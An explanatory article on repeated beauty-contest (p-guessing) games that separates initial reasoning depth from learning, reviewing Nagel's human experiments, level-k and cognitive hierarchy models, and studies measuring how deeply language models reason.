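# Separating initial reasoning depth from learning when language models play repeated beauty-contest games

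## What are reasoning depth and learning in a repeated beauty contest?

In a beauty-contest game, each player picks a number, usually from 0 to 100, and the player closest to the target number, which is p times the average of all the numbers, wins a fixed prize. The organiser announces p, the target multiplier, before anyone chooses, and its most common value is 2/3. The name goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average preference of all the entrants. Readers in such a competition have to predict what the others will pick instead of following their own taste, knowing that the others face the same problem.

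*Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games* (Seel and Tsakas, 2017) traces the version with numbers to Ledoux in 1981 and credits Moulin with bringing it to economists' attention in 1986. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) was the first to use it in the laboratory, to study how many steps ahead people think.

In a single play, each player picks one number, which gives some indication of how far they reasoned about the others. When the same group plays repeatedly and sees the results, guesses usually drift toward an equilibrium. Players may be reasoning more deeply, or they may be learning from the results and adjusting to the last average. The same ambiguity arises when language models play.

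### The rules and the equilibria

Suppose that eleven players choose 14, 10, 22, 23, 30, 11, 16, 37, 18, 19 and 20. This example comes from the instructions given to the models tested in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025). The average is 20, so the target at p = 2/3 is 13.3, and the player who chose 14 wins the prize. The prize is the same whatever the winning number, and coming second earns nothing. Tied players split the prize in Nagel's version, while Kader and Lee draw one winner at random.

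With p = 2/3, the target number cannot exceed 66.7, because the average cannot exceed 100. A player therefore loses nothing by ruling out every number above 66.7. A player who also believes that the others are rational expects nobody to choose above 66.7, so the target cannot exceed 44.4 and every number above that can be ruled out too. The next limits are 29.6 and 19.8. After n rounds of elimination the limit is 100pⁿ, which falls below 1 after twelve rounds, and only 0 remains if the process continues forever. Each further round requires another layer of belief, first that the others are rational, then that they believe the others are rational, and so on.

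For any p below 1, everyone choosing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no single player can gain by switching. Nagel proves this by supposing an equilibrium in which the highest number anyone might choose is above 0. The target must lie below that number, so whoever picks it could improve their chances by going lower, which means this isn't an equilibrium. Two-player games don't require this reasoning, because the lower of two numbers is always closer to two thirds of their average. Choosing 0 is therefore best whatever the opponent does, as Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) point out in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*.

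Nagel notes that when p is above 1, all-0 and all-100 are both equilibria, provided that 2p is smaller than the number of players. If 18 players all choose 0 with p = 4/3 and one of them switches to 100, the average rises to 5.6 and the target to 7.4. The target is still far closer to 0 than to 100, so the player who switched loses. With only two players, the same switch would move the target to 66.7 and win, leaving all-100 as the only equilibrium.

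Some papers name only all-100 as an equilibrium. Kader and Lee do so for p above 1, although their standard group has eleven players and their value of 4/3 easily satisfies the condition for all-0. Seel and Tsakas warn against the informal argument behind this, that raising p above 1 simply reverses the elimination. They prove that for whole-number guesses and p between 1 and half the number of players, elimination removes no numbers. A guess of 0 at p = 4/3 is therefore not irrational in itself, though it is odd because it wins only if nearly everyone else also guesses near 0.

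Experimenters often require whole numbers, and players mostly choose them anyway. By Seel and Tsakas's formulas, if eleven players are restricted to whole numbers, all choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, both at p = 2/3 and at p = 4/3. A model that settles on 1 in the usual game has therefore not stopped short of equilibrium.

### Counting steps

Few people open at 0. Two related models describe where they open instead, and both start from a player who does no strategic thinking.

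In the level-k model, a level-0 player guesses 50 on average, as someone choosing at random would. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and gives the best reply, 50p. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 50p², and a level-k player guesses 50pᵏ. For p = 2/3, the sequence is 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8. For p = 4/3, it rises from 50 to 66.7 to 88.9 and then stops at the maximum guess of 100, which explains why players who reason from 50 end up at all-100 and not at the other equilibrium.

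These figures ignore the effect of a player's own guess on the average. In a group of eleven where the other ten average 50, the guess that exactly hits the target is 32.3, not 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that players computed this correction, which is small except in small groups.

In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a player who does k steps of thinking instead expects the other players to be a mixture of all the lower types. The share of players who do k steps follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. A step-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below, so the share they assign to step j is f(j) divided by the sum of f(0) to f(k−1). The player then guesses p times the average guess that this mixture implies.

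Camerer and colleagues report that τ = 1.5 fits data from many games. At this value, 22.3% of players are at step 0 and 33.5% are at step 1. A step-2 player assumes that everyone else is in one of these two groups, so the shares are rescaled to 40% and 60%. The player then expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. Continuing the calculation to higher steps gives the following guesses for p = 2/3.

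| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The right-hand column barely changes after step 3 and never falls below about 22.3, because a sophisticated player in this model still expects many others to reason less deeply. A guess of 15 is ordinary level-3 play in the level-k model, but no player who reasons at least one step would make it in the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5. So a statement about how many steps a player took means little unless the reader knows which model was used to count them.

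A low count also doesn't prove that a player can't reason further. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, suspect that people stop early mainly because they expect others to stop early, though they call the evidence inconclusive. A player who could reason all the way to 0 but expects an average of 33 should guess 22. Crawford and colleagues also show that different reasoning can produce the same guess. A player who rules out everything above 66.7, assumes the others will average 33.3, the midpoint of the remaining range, and multiplies by 2/3 also arrives at 22.2. Depth in this game therefore describes a player's guess, from which the reasoning can only be inferred.

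### What a round is, for a person and for a language model

In the repeated game, the same group plays several rounds and receives feedback after each, though the amount of feedback varies between experiments. Nagel wrote every chosen number on the blackboard, along with the average and the target number, and announced the winning number and the payoff. Kader and Lee told each player the average, the target and whether that player had won, but not the winning number. Only Nagel's players could therefore see the whole spread of guesses, including any stray 100 that had raised the average.

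People can remember earlier rounds of a game, but a language model in these experiments has to be given that information in its prompt, because its weights, the numerical parameters set in training, stay fixed throughout the game. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, as applied to two-player games with two options. A program combines the rules, the history so far and a question into one prompt, collects the answers, calculates the scores, adds them to the history and sends the longer prompt for the next round.

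In Kader and Lee's version of the beauty contest, eleven copies of the same model play ten rounds. Each copy first receives the rules, and each round then adds its own answer, a line of feedback and a request for the next number to its message history. It never sees the other copies' individual guesses. The opening instruction also tells the model that all rounds are independent of one another, which is odd because the model is supposed to use the record of earlier rounds.

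A prompt can supply part of a player's reasoning. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains two prompts for a repeated beauty contest. Both list the rules, the history and the current points. The plainer one ends with an instruction to reflect and then guess. The other gives the model three questions to work through, starting with the previous round's target and going on to how the other players will adjust to it. A model that follows those steps will base its guess on the last target because the experimenter told it to, so the experimenter is partly responsible for how its guesses change from round to round.

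In-context adaptation is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from text in its prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. It is more commonly called in-context learning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) dates its discovery as a systematic finding to OpenAI's GPT-3, which could translate a new word after being given a few pairs of English and French words. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) say that how this works is still largely unknown, and they offer a partial explanation. They show that running part of a network on a prompt with examples is mathematically equivalent to running it without the examples after a small change to some of its weights. However, the stored weights do not change, and the effect disappears when the text is removed.

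A researcher can delete a model's record of round 1 and collect a new first guess as often as they like, which isn't possible with people because they remember round 1. Kader and Lee collected 100 independent answers from each model this way for their one-shot games.

### Initial depth and learning

Initial depth is the number of reasoning steps, counted from 50, implied by a player's first guess, before any feedback. Nagel analysed round 1 separately because players at that point know nothing about how the others behave and must form expectations on some other basis. Crawford and colleagues accept first-round guesses from repeated games as initial responses only if players regard their own influence on later guesses as negligible. They find this plausible except in groups of three, where one unusual first guess can noticeably change the other two players' next guesses.

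"Initial" means before any feedback in this particular game, so the player may already know about games like it. Kader and Lee suggest that their models did badly at p = 4/3 because the games in their training text nearly all iterate downward. If they are right, a model's first guess at p = 2/3 partly reflects training text about the game.

Learning is a change in guesses caused by what earlier rounds revealed. A change alone does not show learning, since guesses can also change because a player thinks again or because a language model samples its answers with some randomness. From round 2 on, players also have a better reference point than 50, usually the previous average, so iteration steps should be counted from there. Each multiplication of the reference point by p is one step. Suppose the average in round 1 was 36 and a player guesses 24 in round 2. That guess is 1.8 steps from 50 but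 exactly one step from 36, so a player who opened at 33.3, one step from 50, has reasoned no further than before.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, makes a related distinction between a static level, which a player chooses once and keeps for the whole game, and a dynamic level, which the player revises over the rounds. Teo argues that language models are static players, based on evidence from a repeated public goods game in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Teo's beauty contest lasts only one round, so it can measure only initial depth.

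A model's tenth guess comes after it has seen nine rounds of results, so anyone who uses that guess to predict how the model will act in a situation it meets once, such as a single sealed bid, will overrate it. The first guess can be just as misleading about how fast a model will adjust to a particular group of opponents, since a model that opens at 50 may follow the average down quickly and one that opens at 15 may stay there.

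## Why is convergence toward equilibrium not evidence of deeper reasoning?

When p is below 1, groups usually average less than 50 in the first round, so anyone who takes the results into account starts the second round from a lower number. If they then reason the same way, their guess still falls. Falling guesses alone therefore do not show that anyone is reasoning further. Nagel made this argument in 1995 and tested it experimentally.

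### The experiment and its first round

Nagel ran three sessions with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3. In each session, 15 to 18 people played four rounds together, and nobody took part in more than one session. The players knew the number of rounds in advance. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, then worth about $13.

First guesses were far from equilibrium. They averaged 27.1 at p = 1/2, 36.7 at p = 2/3 and 60.1 at p = 4/3. In the sessions with p below 1, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10. At p = 4/3, only 10% chose 99, 100 or 1.

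Nagel then checked whether the guesses clustered around whole numbers of steps from 50. At p = 2/3, for example, she counted guesses from 30 to 37 as one step and guesses from 20 to 25 as two, and compared these ranges with the gaps between them. At all three multipliers, significantly more guesses fell inside the ranges than an even spread would produce. Nearly half of the guesses at p = 1/2 and p = 2/3 were one or two steps from 50, and 6% to 10% were three or more steps away.

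She also tried 100 as the starting point, where a player would begin if they ruled out impossible targets from the top, but this worked badly. At p = 4/3, every step from 100 stays at 100, so it can't explain the median first guess of 66.

The first target was about 13.5 at p = 1/2 and about 25 at p = 2/3, both roughly two steps from 50. Players who stopped after two steps therefore did well, and a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

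### Counting from the previous average

If x is the guess and r is the reference point, the number of steps is

ln(r / x) / ln(1 / p).

Nagel set the reference point r at 50 in round 1 and at the previous round's average afterwards. A player who multiplies that average by p best responds to the assumption that the others will repeat their last choices. This is the same reasoning that leads to 50p in round 1, but it starts from an observed average.

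In her fourth session, with p = 2/3, the choice of reference point makes a large difference.

| Round | Average guess | Steps from 50 | Steps from the previous average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7 | 0.6 | – |
| 2 | 28.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The group seems to reason more than four times as deeply at the end as at the beginning if we count steps of reasoning from 50. But it takes a little under one step in rounds 2 and 3, and only half a step in round 4, when we count from the previous round's average.

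Apart from rounding, each number in the "steps from 50" column is the 0.6 steps from round 1 plus the steps taken from the previous round's average in each round since. This total rises whenever the average falls, whatever the cause, so it can't show whether deeper reasoning was responsible.

If every player takes exactly one step of reasoning from the previous round's average, starting from 50, the group's average guess is 50pᵗ in round t. At p = 2/3, the guesses in the first four rounds are 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9, which are also the guesses of level-1, level-2, level-3 and level-4 players in a single game. An observer who counts steps from 50 in every round would conclude that every player had risen one level per round, even though nobody has changed how they reason. If everyone took two steps each time, their apparent level would rise by two per round.

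Guesses can move toward equilibrium without any reasoning. A player in session 4 who opened at 50 and then copied the previous round's average would have guessed 50, 39.7, 28.6 and 20.2. Measured from 50, that player's depth would rise from 0 to 2.2.

Vié (2021), in *Evolutionary Strategies with Analogy Partitions in p-guessing Games*, produced a similar effect with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly improves a pool of candidate answers. It scores each candidate by how close it comes to p times each of the others, averages good candidates to create new ones and occasionally shifts one at random. When p is always below 1, the program gets close to equilibrium after about 20 iterations. Vié found that more iterations made it resemble a higher-level player, although its procedure stayed the same. Learning can therefore produce what looks like deeper reasoning, although this result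 doesn't show that people learn this way. Language models can also start with shallow reasoning and still converge. The agents in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below the human players in earlier experiments, but approached equilibrium in a similar way.

### How many steps players took in later rounds

Guesses in Nagel's sessions fell steadily when p was below 1. After the first round, 135 of 144 guesses at p = 1/2 were lower than the same player's previous guess, as were 163 of 201 at p = 2/3. She grouped all of these guesses by how many steps they were from the previous average, rounded to the nearest whole step. The table gives the percentage of players in each group.

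| Steps from the previous average | p = 1/2, round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | p = 2/3, round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess above that average | 10.4 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 27.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 60.4 | 29.2 | 31.3 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 11.9 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| More than 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 20.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

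Two steps is the most common choice in every column. The median guess fell in every session, but most players showed no tendency to go beyond two steps, so Nagel concluded that the data do not support increasing depth of reasoning.

Taking two steps was also usually the best choice. In at least five of the seven sessions with p below 1, the best guess in each of the first three rounds was about two steps below the reference point. If the group as a whole takes about one step, the new average is roughly p times the old one. The target is p times the new average, so it is about two steps below the old average. In round 3 of session 4, the target was 13.5, which is 1.9 steps below the previous average of 28.6. A player who took four steps would have guessed 5.6, which was much too low.

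Constant depth also helps explain why guesses fell faster at p = 1/2 than at p = 2/3, because each step of reasoning lowers a guess more when p is smaller. Two steps take a player to 25% of the previous average when p is 1/2, but only to 44% when p is 2/3. Nagel found that the median fell by 88% to 98% between the first and last rounds at p = 1/2 and by 70% to 91% at p = 2/3. Using speed of convergence to measure depth would wrongly suggest that the people in the p = 1/2 sessions were better reasoners.

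### Learning from the last error

If players don't reason more deeply over time, something else must explain how they choose their next guess. Nagel proposed learning-direction theory, which Reinhard Selten and others had used in earlier experiments. Under this theory, players consider which change would have worked better last time and then move in that direction. The theory doesn't specify how far they move.

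She applied it to each player's adjustment factor, which is their guess divided by the reference point. The factor that would have hit the target is p times the current average, divided by the same reference point. In the next round, a player should lower a factor that was too high and raise one that was too low.

In session 4, the first average was 39.7 and the target was 26.5, so the best factor was 26.5/50 = 0.53. A player who guessed 33 had a factor of 0.66, which was too high, so the theory predicts a lower factor in round 2 and therefore a guess below 0.66 × 39.7 = 26.2. A player who guessed 20 had a factor of 0.40, which was too low, so the theory predicts a round-2 guess above 15.9. If this second player then chooses 18, their guess is closer to 0 than before, but it is 2.0 steps from the reference point instead of 2.3.

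A lower adjustment factor always means more steps, so the theory allows a player's depth to rise or fall. Players move toward the best depth, taking fewer steps if they took too many before and more if they took too few. If the best depth stays near two steps, most players should end up near that depth, which may be why the most common depth didn't rise.

Nagel left out guesses that had won a prize because there were too few to analyse. Across the sessions with p below 1, 67% to 78% of the remaining changes went in the predicted direction, with an average of 73%. She would expect 50% if experience were irrelevant. The simpler idea that players lower their factor whatever happened to them fit only 51% to 69% of changes, with an average of 58%.

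However, 50% is too easy a benchmark. Players who learned nothing and drew a new adjustment factor at random from the same distribution each round would exceed it. Someone whose factor was too high probably had a high draw, so their next one will probably be lower. By chance alone, 75% of changes will go in the predicted direction if the best factor is in the middle of the distribution, and 72% if it is only a third of the way up. Nagel's 73% is therefore weak evidence that players were responding to their errors. The problem doesn't affect her count of steps, which makes no assumption about how players adjust.

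Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental 'Beauty Contest' Games*, provide a clearer case of guesses falling without deeper reasoning. They ran versions in which the target was half (p = 1/2) of the average, median or highest guess. In the early rounds of the highest-guess version, most players found they had guessed too low, and most of those players then used fewer steps of reasoning. The median guess still fell between rounds 1 and 4 in all four sessions.

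Learning-direction theory did less well in longer games. In Duffy and Nagel's ten-round sessions, it often failed to predict most players' changes after round 4, especially in the version of the game based on the highest guess. Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998), in *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"*, rejected the theory in ten-round games with groups of three or seven. Duffy and Nagel suspect the theory fails because it uses only the last result. A single extreme guess can pull the average away from its trend, and players may then have good reason not to follow that average.

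### Why play settles fastest at p = 4/3

At p = 4/3, guesses in Nagel's sessions moved up instead of down, toward the equilibrium at 100. Exactly 100 was the choice of 16% of players in round 2, 59% in round 3 and 68% in round 4. At p = 1/2, only three of 48 players chose 0 in round 4, although more than half of the guesses were below 1. At p = 2/3, only one of 67 players guessed below 1 in that round.

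The difference comes from the game's cap of 100 on guesses. One step of reasoning from the first-round average of 60.1 leads to 80.2, and a second would lead to 106.9, which is above the cap. Once a player expects the average to exceed 75, they expect a target above 100, so their best guess is 100 and further reasoning doesn't change it. In Nagel's sessions, 100 was already the best choice in round 2, so from then on players had a fixed answer to find.

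When p is below 1, each step leads to a smaller number that is still above 0. The best guess also keeps changing as the other players adjust, and it was never 0 in any of Nagel's sessions. A player has to keep working out how far the group's guesses will fall.

When p = 4/3, a guess of 100 in round 4 is almost no evidence of depth, since a player who takes one step from a high average gives the same answer as a player who takes ten. Some guesses below 100 are equally uninformative, because a few players wrote that they were trying to pull the average back down, or that a shared prize was too small to be worth giving the obvious right answer. If reaching equilibrium measured depth, the p = 4/3 players would have to reason much more deeply than the p = 2/3 players, but their first guesses gave no sign of this. At each of the three multipliers, only 6% to 10% of players took three or more steps.

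### How secure is the count?

Nagel assumed that players in later rounds started from the previous average because it was a natural candidate, but nobody observed them doing so. The later data support this assumption less well than the first-round data support a starting point of 50. From round 2 on, guesses no longer clustered significantly around whole steps. In their written comments, most players mentioned only that the average would fall, and there were fewer exact calculations than in round 1. "Two steps" in a later round therefore describes where a guess landed, and the player may not have thought in steps at all.

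In session 4, the average fell from 39.7 to 28.6, a drop of 28%. A player who extends the trend by expecting another 28% drop predicts an average of 20.6 and guesses two thirds of it, 13.7. This guess is very close to the actual target and counts as 1.8 steps from the previous average, although the player did not consider what anyone else was thinking.

If players started from the previous target instead of the previous average, every count in rounds 2 to 4 would be exactly one step lower. Any trend across those rounds would stay the same, and only the comparison with round 1 would change.

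The choice between the average and the median has a larger effect, because a few high guesses can hold the average up. The median first guess in the four p = 2/3 sessions was 0.9 to 1.4 steps from 50. By round 4, the median guess was 4.0 to 6.9 steps from 50, but only 1.7 to 3.0 steps from the previous average. Moving the reference point removes most of the apparent increase in depth. If the previous median is the reference point instead, the round-4 figures for the four sessions are 0.8, 2.7, 0.6 and 1.1, and only the second is clearly higher than in round 1. The players had seen every guess on the blackboard, so they could have started from either number.

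The table of steps also shows some movement by round 4. The share of players taking three or more steps rose from 19% in round 2 to 33% in round 4 at p = 2/3, and from 29% to 44% at p = 1/2. In the last round, three steps was the most common choice, or tied for it, in three of the seven sessions. The increase at p = 1/2 is hard to interpret because the numbers had become so small. The round 3 averages were between 2.4 and 5.3, so a player who then wrote 1 instead of 0.5, perhaps just by rounding, would be counted as one step lower. The increase at p = 2/3 is harder to dismiss for this reason because the averages there were still between 10 and 20.2.

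Stahl (1996), in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, reanalysed the guesses of the same 115 players at p = 1/2 and p = 2/3 and, contrary to Nagel, found what Stahl considered strong support for increasing depth. In Stahl's model, each player begins with a preference for taking zero, one, two or three steps from the previous average, then shifts toward the number of steps that would have been most likely to win. This model fit much better than one in which players never systematically change their number of steps. It also fit better than a version of learning-direction theory, to which Stahl had to add an assumption about how far players move. According to the estimates, players who began with zero or one step mostly switched to two, and in three sessions many had moved on to three by round 4.

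Stahl nevertheless counts steps from the previous average, as Nagel does, and doesn't treat the fall in guesses as evidence of deeper reasoning in itself. They disagree about whether a smaller change in depth remains once the moving reference point is accounted for. In Stahl's model, that change also comes from learning, because players take two steps after seeing that two steps would have won. Nagel's evidence therefore shows that deeper reasoning doesn't explain the whole fall in guesses, but it doesn't establish that each player's depth is fixed. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) cites several later studies that found shifts to higher levels with experience.

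Four rounds may also be too few to show whether depth increases. Duffy and Nagel found no significant increase over four rounds in any of their versions, but in the ten-round game based on the median, players appeared to take more steps of reasoning toward the end. Extreme guesses have little influence on a median, so players there had less reason to hold back in case someone named a high number. The same caution could make players in the ordinary game look shallower than they are. But only one group played the ten-round median game, so the increase could be peculiar to that group.

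## How is a language model's initial depth measured from its first guess?

Researchers measure initial depth by sending a language model the same question many times, each time with an empty history. If they asked it repeatedly in one conversation, its earlier answers would be in the prompt and could lead it to repeat or vary them.

Kader and Lee used this procedure in the one-shot part of their study. They tested three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three reasoning models (OpenAI o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking), which are trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. Newer models have since replaced all six, so their scores now matter less than what they show about the method.

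### Collecting the guesses

Kader and Lee first checked that each model understood the game. They asked each question about the rules 25 times, with no record of earlier answers. They also told the model what the other ten players had chosen and asked which number would earn the most. In the check for p = 2/3, the others chose 0, 80, 43, 70, 21, 33, 37, 18, 50 and 50, and any whole number from 22 to 31 won. All six models passed these checks at every multiplier.

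A first guess combines a prediction of what the others will choose with a best reply to that prediction, and the check tests only the reply. If a model passes the check and then guesses 50, poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason. The check is weaker for two players because the opponent chooses 20 and every number from 0 to 19 wins. A model can pass by multiplying 20 by 2/3, without noticing that the lower number always wins.

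The game prompt tells the model to act as a human decision maker playing against other humans. It gives the rules with two worked examples and asks for one number. Kader and Lee included the examples because the models then did better on the best-reply questions, but a model might also guess close to a number it saw in an example. In one example, the winning guess is 14, which is close to the level-3 guess of 14.8.

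They compare the 100 answers for each version of the game to a laboratory experiment with 100 people, but the two samples vary for different reasons. If 40 people guess 33 and 60 guess 22, some reasoned further than others, whereas a single model that produces the same answers has roughly a 40% chance of guessing 33 each time. Teo likewise describes simulated players as random and human players as heterogeneous. Teo also predicts that raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, will spread the answers around one level without reproducing a human mix of levels. In Kader and Lee's study, changing the temperature had little effect on measured depth.

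Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise only for that model and that exact wording of the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated τ in the basic game is 2.87, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.87 to 2.87, so another 100 answers to the same prompt would probably give the same result.

### Estimating levels from the guesses

An average can hide what a model usually does. Half the answers could be 33 and half 11, which would average 22 even though no answer was at level 2. Kader and Lee therefore estimate what share of the answers falls at each level. They allow for levels 0 to 4 and a type that plays the equilibrium, and choose the shares that make the observed answers most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and the quantity to maximise is

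ln L = Σᵢ ln( Σₖ fₖ hₖ(yᵢ) ),

where yᵢ is the i-th answer, fₖ is the share of level k, and hₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that a level-k player would give that answer. A level-0 player is equally likely to choose any of the 101 whole numbers. Every other type aims at its predicted number, such as 22.2 for level 2 at p = 2/3, but misses by a random error whose typical size is also estimated from the data.

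Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2. An answer of 24 is then about 14 times as probable for a level-2 player as for a level-0 player, so it counts mainly toward level 2. An answer of 28 lies between the predictions for levels 1 and 2, and is more probable for a level-0 player than for either. The level-0 share therefore includes answers far from every predicted number, even if careful reasoning produced them.

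In the cognitive hierarchy model, τ determines both the share of each type and the number that type aims at, so τ and the size of the errors are the only parameters to estimate. Kader and Lee's formula for the numbers the types aim at omits the multiplication by p. Their description in words includes it, as does the formula in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026).

τ and level-k levels are on different scales. At p = 2/3 and τ = 4.42, a player who takes four steps in the cognitive hierarchy model guesses 16.0, which corresponds to only 2.8 steps in the level-k model. This may be why o1 has an estimated τ of 4.42 in the one-shot game but opens at about level 2 in Kader and Lee's ten-round games.

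### One model, several depths

The table gives estimates of τ for three of the models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The groups have eleven players except in the last row, where p is 2/3. The human estimates use data from earlier experiments, with different people in each row.

| Game | GPT-4 | OpenAI o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2/3 | 2.39 (2.23–2.46) | 4.42 (4.00–4.77) | 4.00 (0.00–4.23) | 0.00 (0.00–1.09) |
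| p = 1/2 | 0.56 (0.56–0.79) | 2.52 (2.52–2.99) | 2.83 (2.70–2.99) | 1.08 (0.00–2.14) |
| p = 4/3 | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.95 (0.74–0.96) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.36 (0.00–0.57) |
| Two players | 0.87 (0.79–0.94) | 7.09 (6.42–8.00) | 2.33 (2.24–2.42) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |

GPT-4's estimated depth is higher than the human estimate at p = 2/3 but about half the human estimate at p = 1/2, although the human interval at p = 1/2 is wide enough to include GPT-4's estimate. The estimates for o1 range from 0.95 to 7.09. No single estimate describes how deeply a model reasons in general, so researchers shouldn't report a result from one multiplier as a stable trait.

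The human estimate of τ at p = 2/3 is 0, which means that everyone chose at random, yet the first guesses it is based on, from Nagel's 67 players, clustered around one and two steps from 50. This may be because people's guesses are scattered, while a model tends to repeat a few numbers. Scattered guesses often miss the predicted numbers and so count toward level 0. If so, part of the gap between models and people reflects how scattered their guesses are. But part of it is real, because Kader and Lee also compared the raw guesses at p = 2/3 and found that four of the six models, including all three in the table, guessed lower than Nagel's players.

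A τ of 0 doesn't always mean random play for language models either. At p = 4/3, all three reasoning models gave some non-random answers, but Kader and Lee estimated a τ of 0 for two of them. In another game, they attributed a similar mismatch to answers clustering around several separate numbers, a pattern that the cognitive hierarchy model fits poorly.

### Remembered answers

A language model's training text probably states that people guess about 33 or 22 in this game and that the equilibrium is 0, so the model could repeat one of these numbers without working anything out. Changing the multiplier p can help detect this, because a remembered 22 counts as 2.0 steps at p = 2/3, 1.2 at p = 1/2 and 3.7 at p = 0.8. A model that takes two steps of reasoning would guess 12.5 at p = 1/2 and 32 at p = 0.8.

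In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of five models in 16 versions of the game, using a new conversation for each answer. Against university students, GPT-4o's average guess was 22.0 at p = 2/3 and 20.4 at p = 1/2. These averages correspond to 2.0 and 1.3 steps. By the same calculation, Nagel's players took 0.8 and 0.9 steps, about the same number at both multipliers.

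The other four models also took fewer steps at p = 1/2, and the estimated τ fell for all six of Kader and Lee's models. Partial recall of answers to the 2/3 game would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of stopping at any number that seems low enough, whatever the multiplier. Since p = 1/2 is also a common textbook value, a multiplier such as 0.83 would be a better test.

Changing the wording is another way to check whether a model is remembering an answer. Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote their prompt with synonyms, then turned the game into a television show in which contestants put up to 100 stones into a pot. The table gives the average guess at p = 2/3 in groups of 18, with the number of steps from 50 in brackets.

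| Model | Original | Synonyms | Television show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 (2.8) | 17.0 (2.7) | 17.0 (2.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 (3.0) | 7.5 (4.7) | 13.6 (3.2) |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 (2.0) | 18.7 (2.4) | 22.6 (2.0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 (2.0) | 33.5 (1.0) | 29.0 (1.3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 (7.1) | 6.6 (5.0) | 0.0 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that their main findings survive the rewording, and the models keep roughly the same order. An individual model's measured depth is less stable. Synonyms alone moved GPT-4o mini from level 2 to level 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 3.0 steps to 4.7. GPT-4o mini's average changed by 11.3, more than 20 times the standard error of its original average. Spreading the same number of answers over several wordings would therefore give a more reliable estimate.

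A model could still answer from memory in the television show version, because players still aim for the number closest to p times the average, a rule the model could easily recognise. Llama 4 Maverick moved all the way to the textbook equilibrium in this version.

### Low guesses and low opinions of opponents

A guess of 22 may reflect what a model expects of its opponents rather than the limit of its reasoning. Telling the model more about its opponents can help distinguish these cases. Alekseenko and colleagues described the opponents in several ways, including by their scores on a cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist an obvious but wrong answer. These are the average guesses at p = 2/3, in groups of 18 for the first two columns and 24 for the others.

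| Model | Economics students | Game theory conference | Low reflection score | High reflection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6 | 15.3 | 27.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.7 | 21.6 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 0.7 | 23.1 | 0.5 |

Every model guessed lower against the more sophisticated group, the conference audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 1.9 reasoning steps against the students and 4.7 against the audience, so its guess against the students did not show the most steps it could take.

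But the prompt also describes the model as a member of the same group as its opponents, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model that guesses high against people with low reflection scores may expect them to guess high, or it may be imitating one of them. Kader and Lee's instruction to act as a human decision maker creates a similar problem.

In October 2025, Kim asked 28 models to play at p = 2/3 without assigning them a human role (*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, 2025). The models played against humans, other AI models, and AI models like themselves, with 50 answers collected for each version. GPT-5's median guess was 21.8 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median was 20 against humans, 9 against other AI models, and 7.5 against models like itself. Of the 28 models, 23 guessed significantly lower against other AI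 models than against humans.

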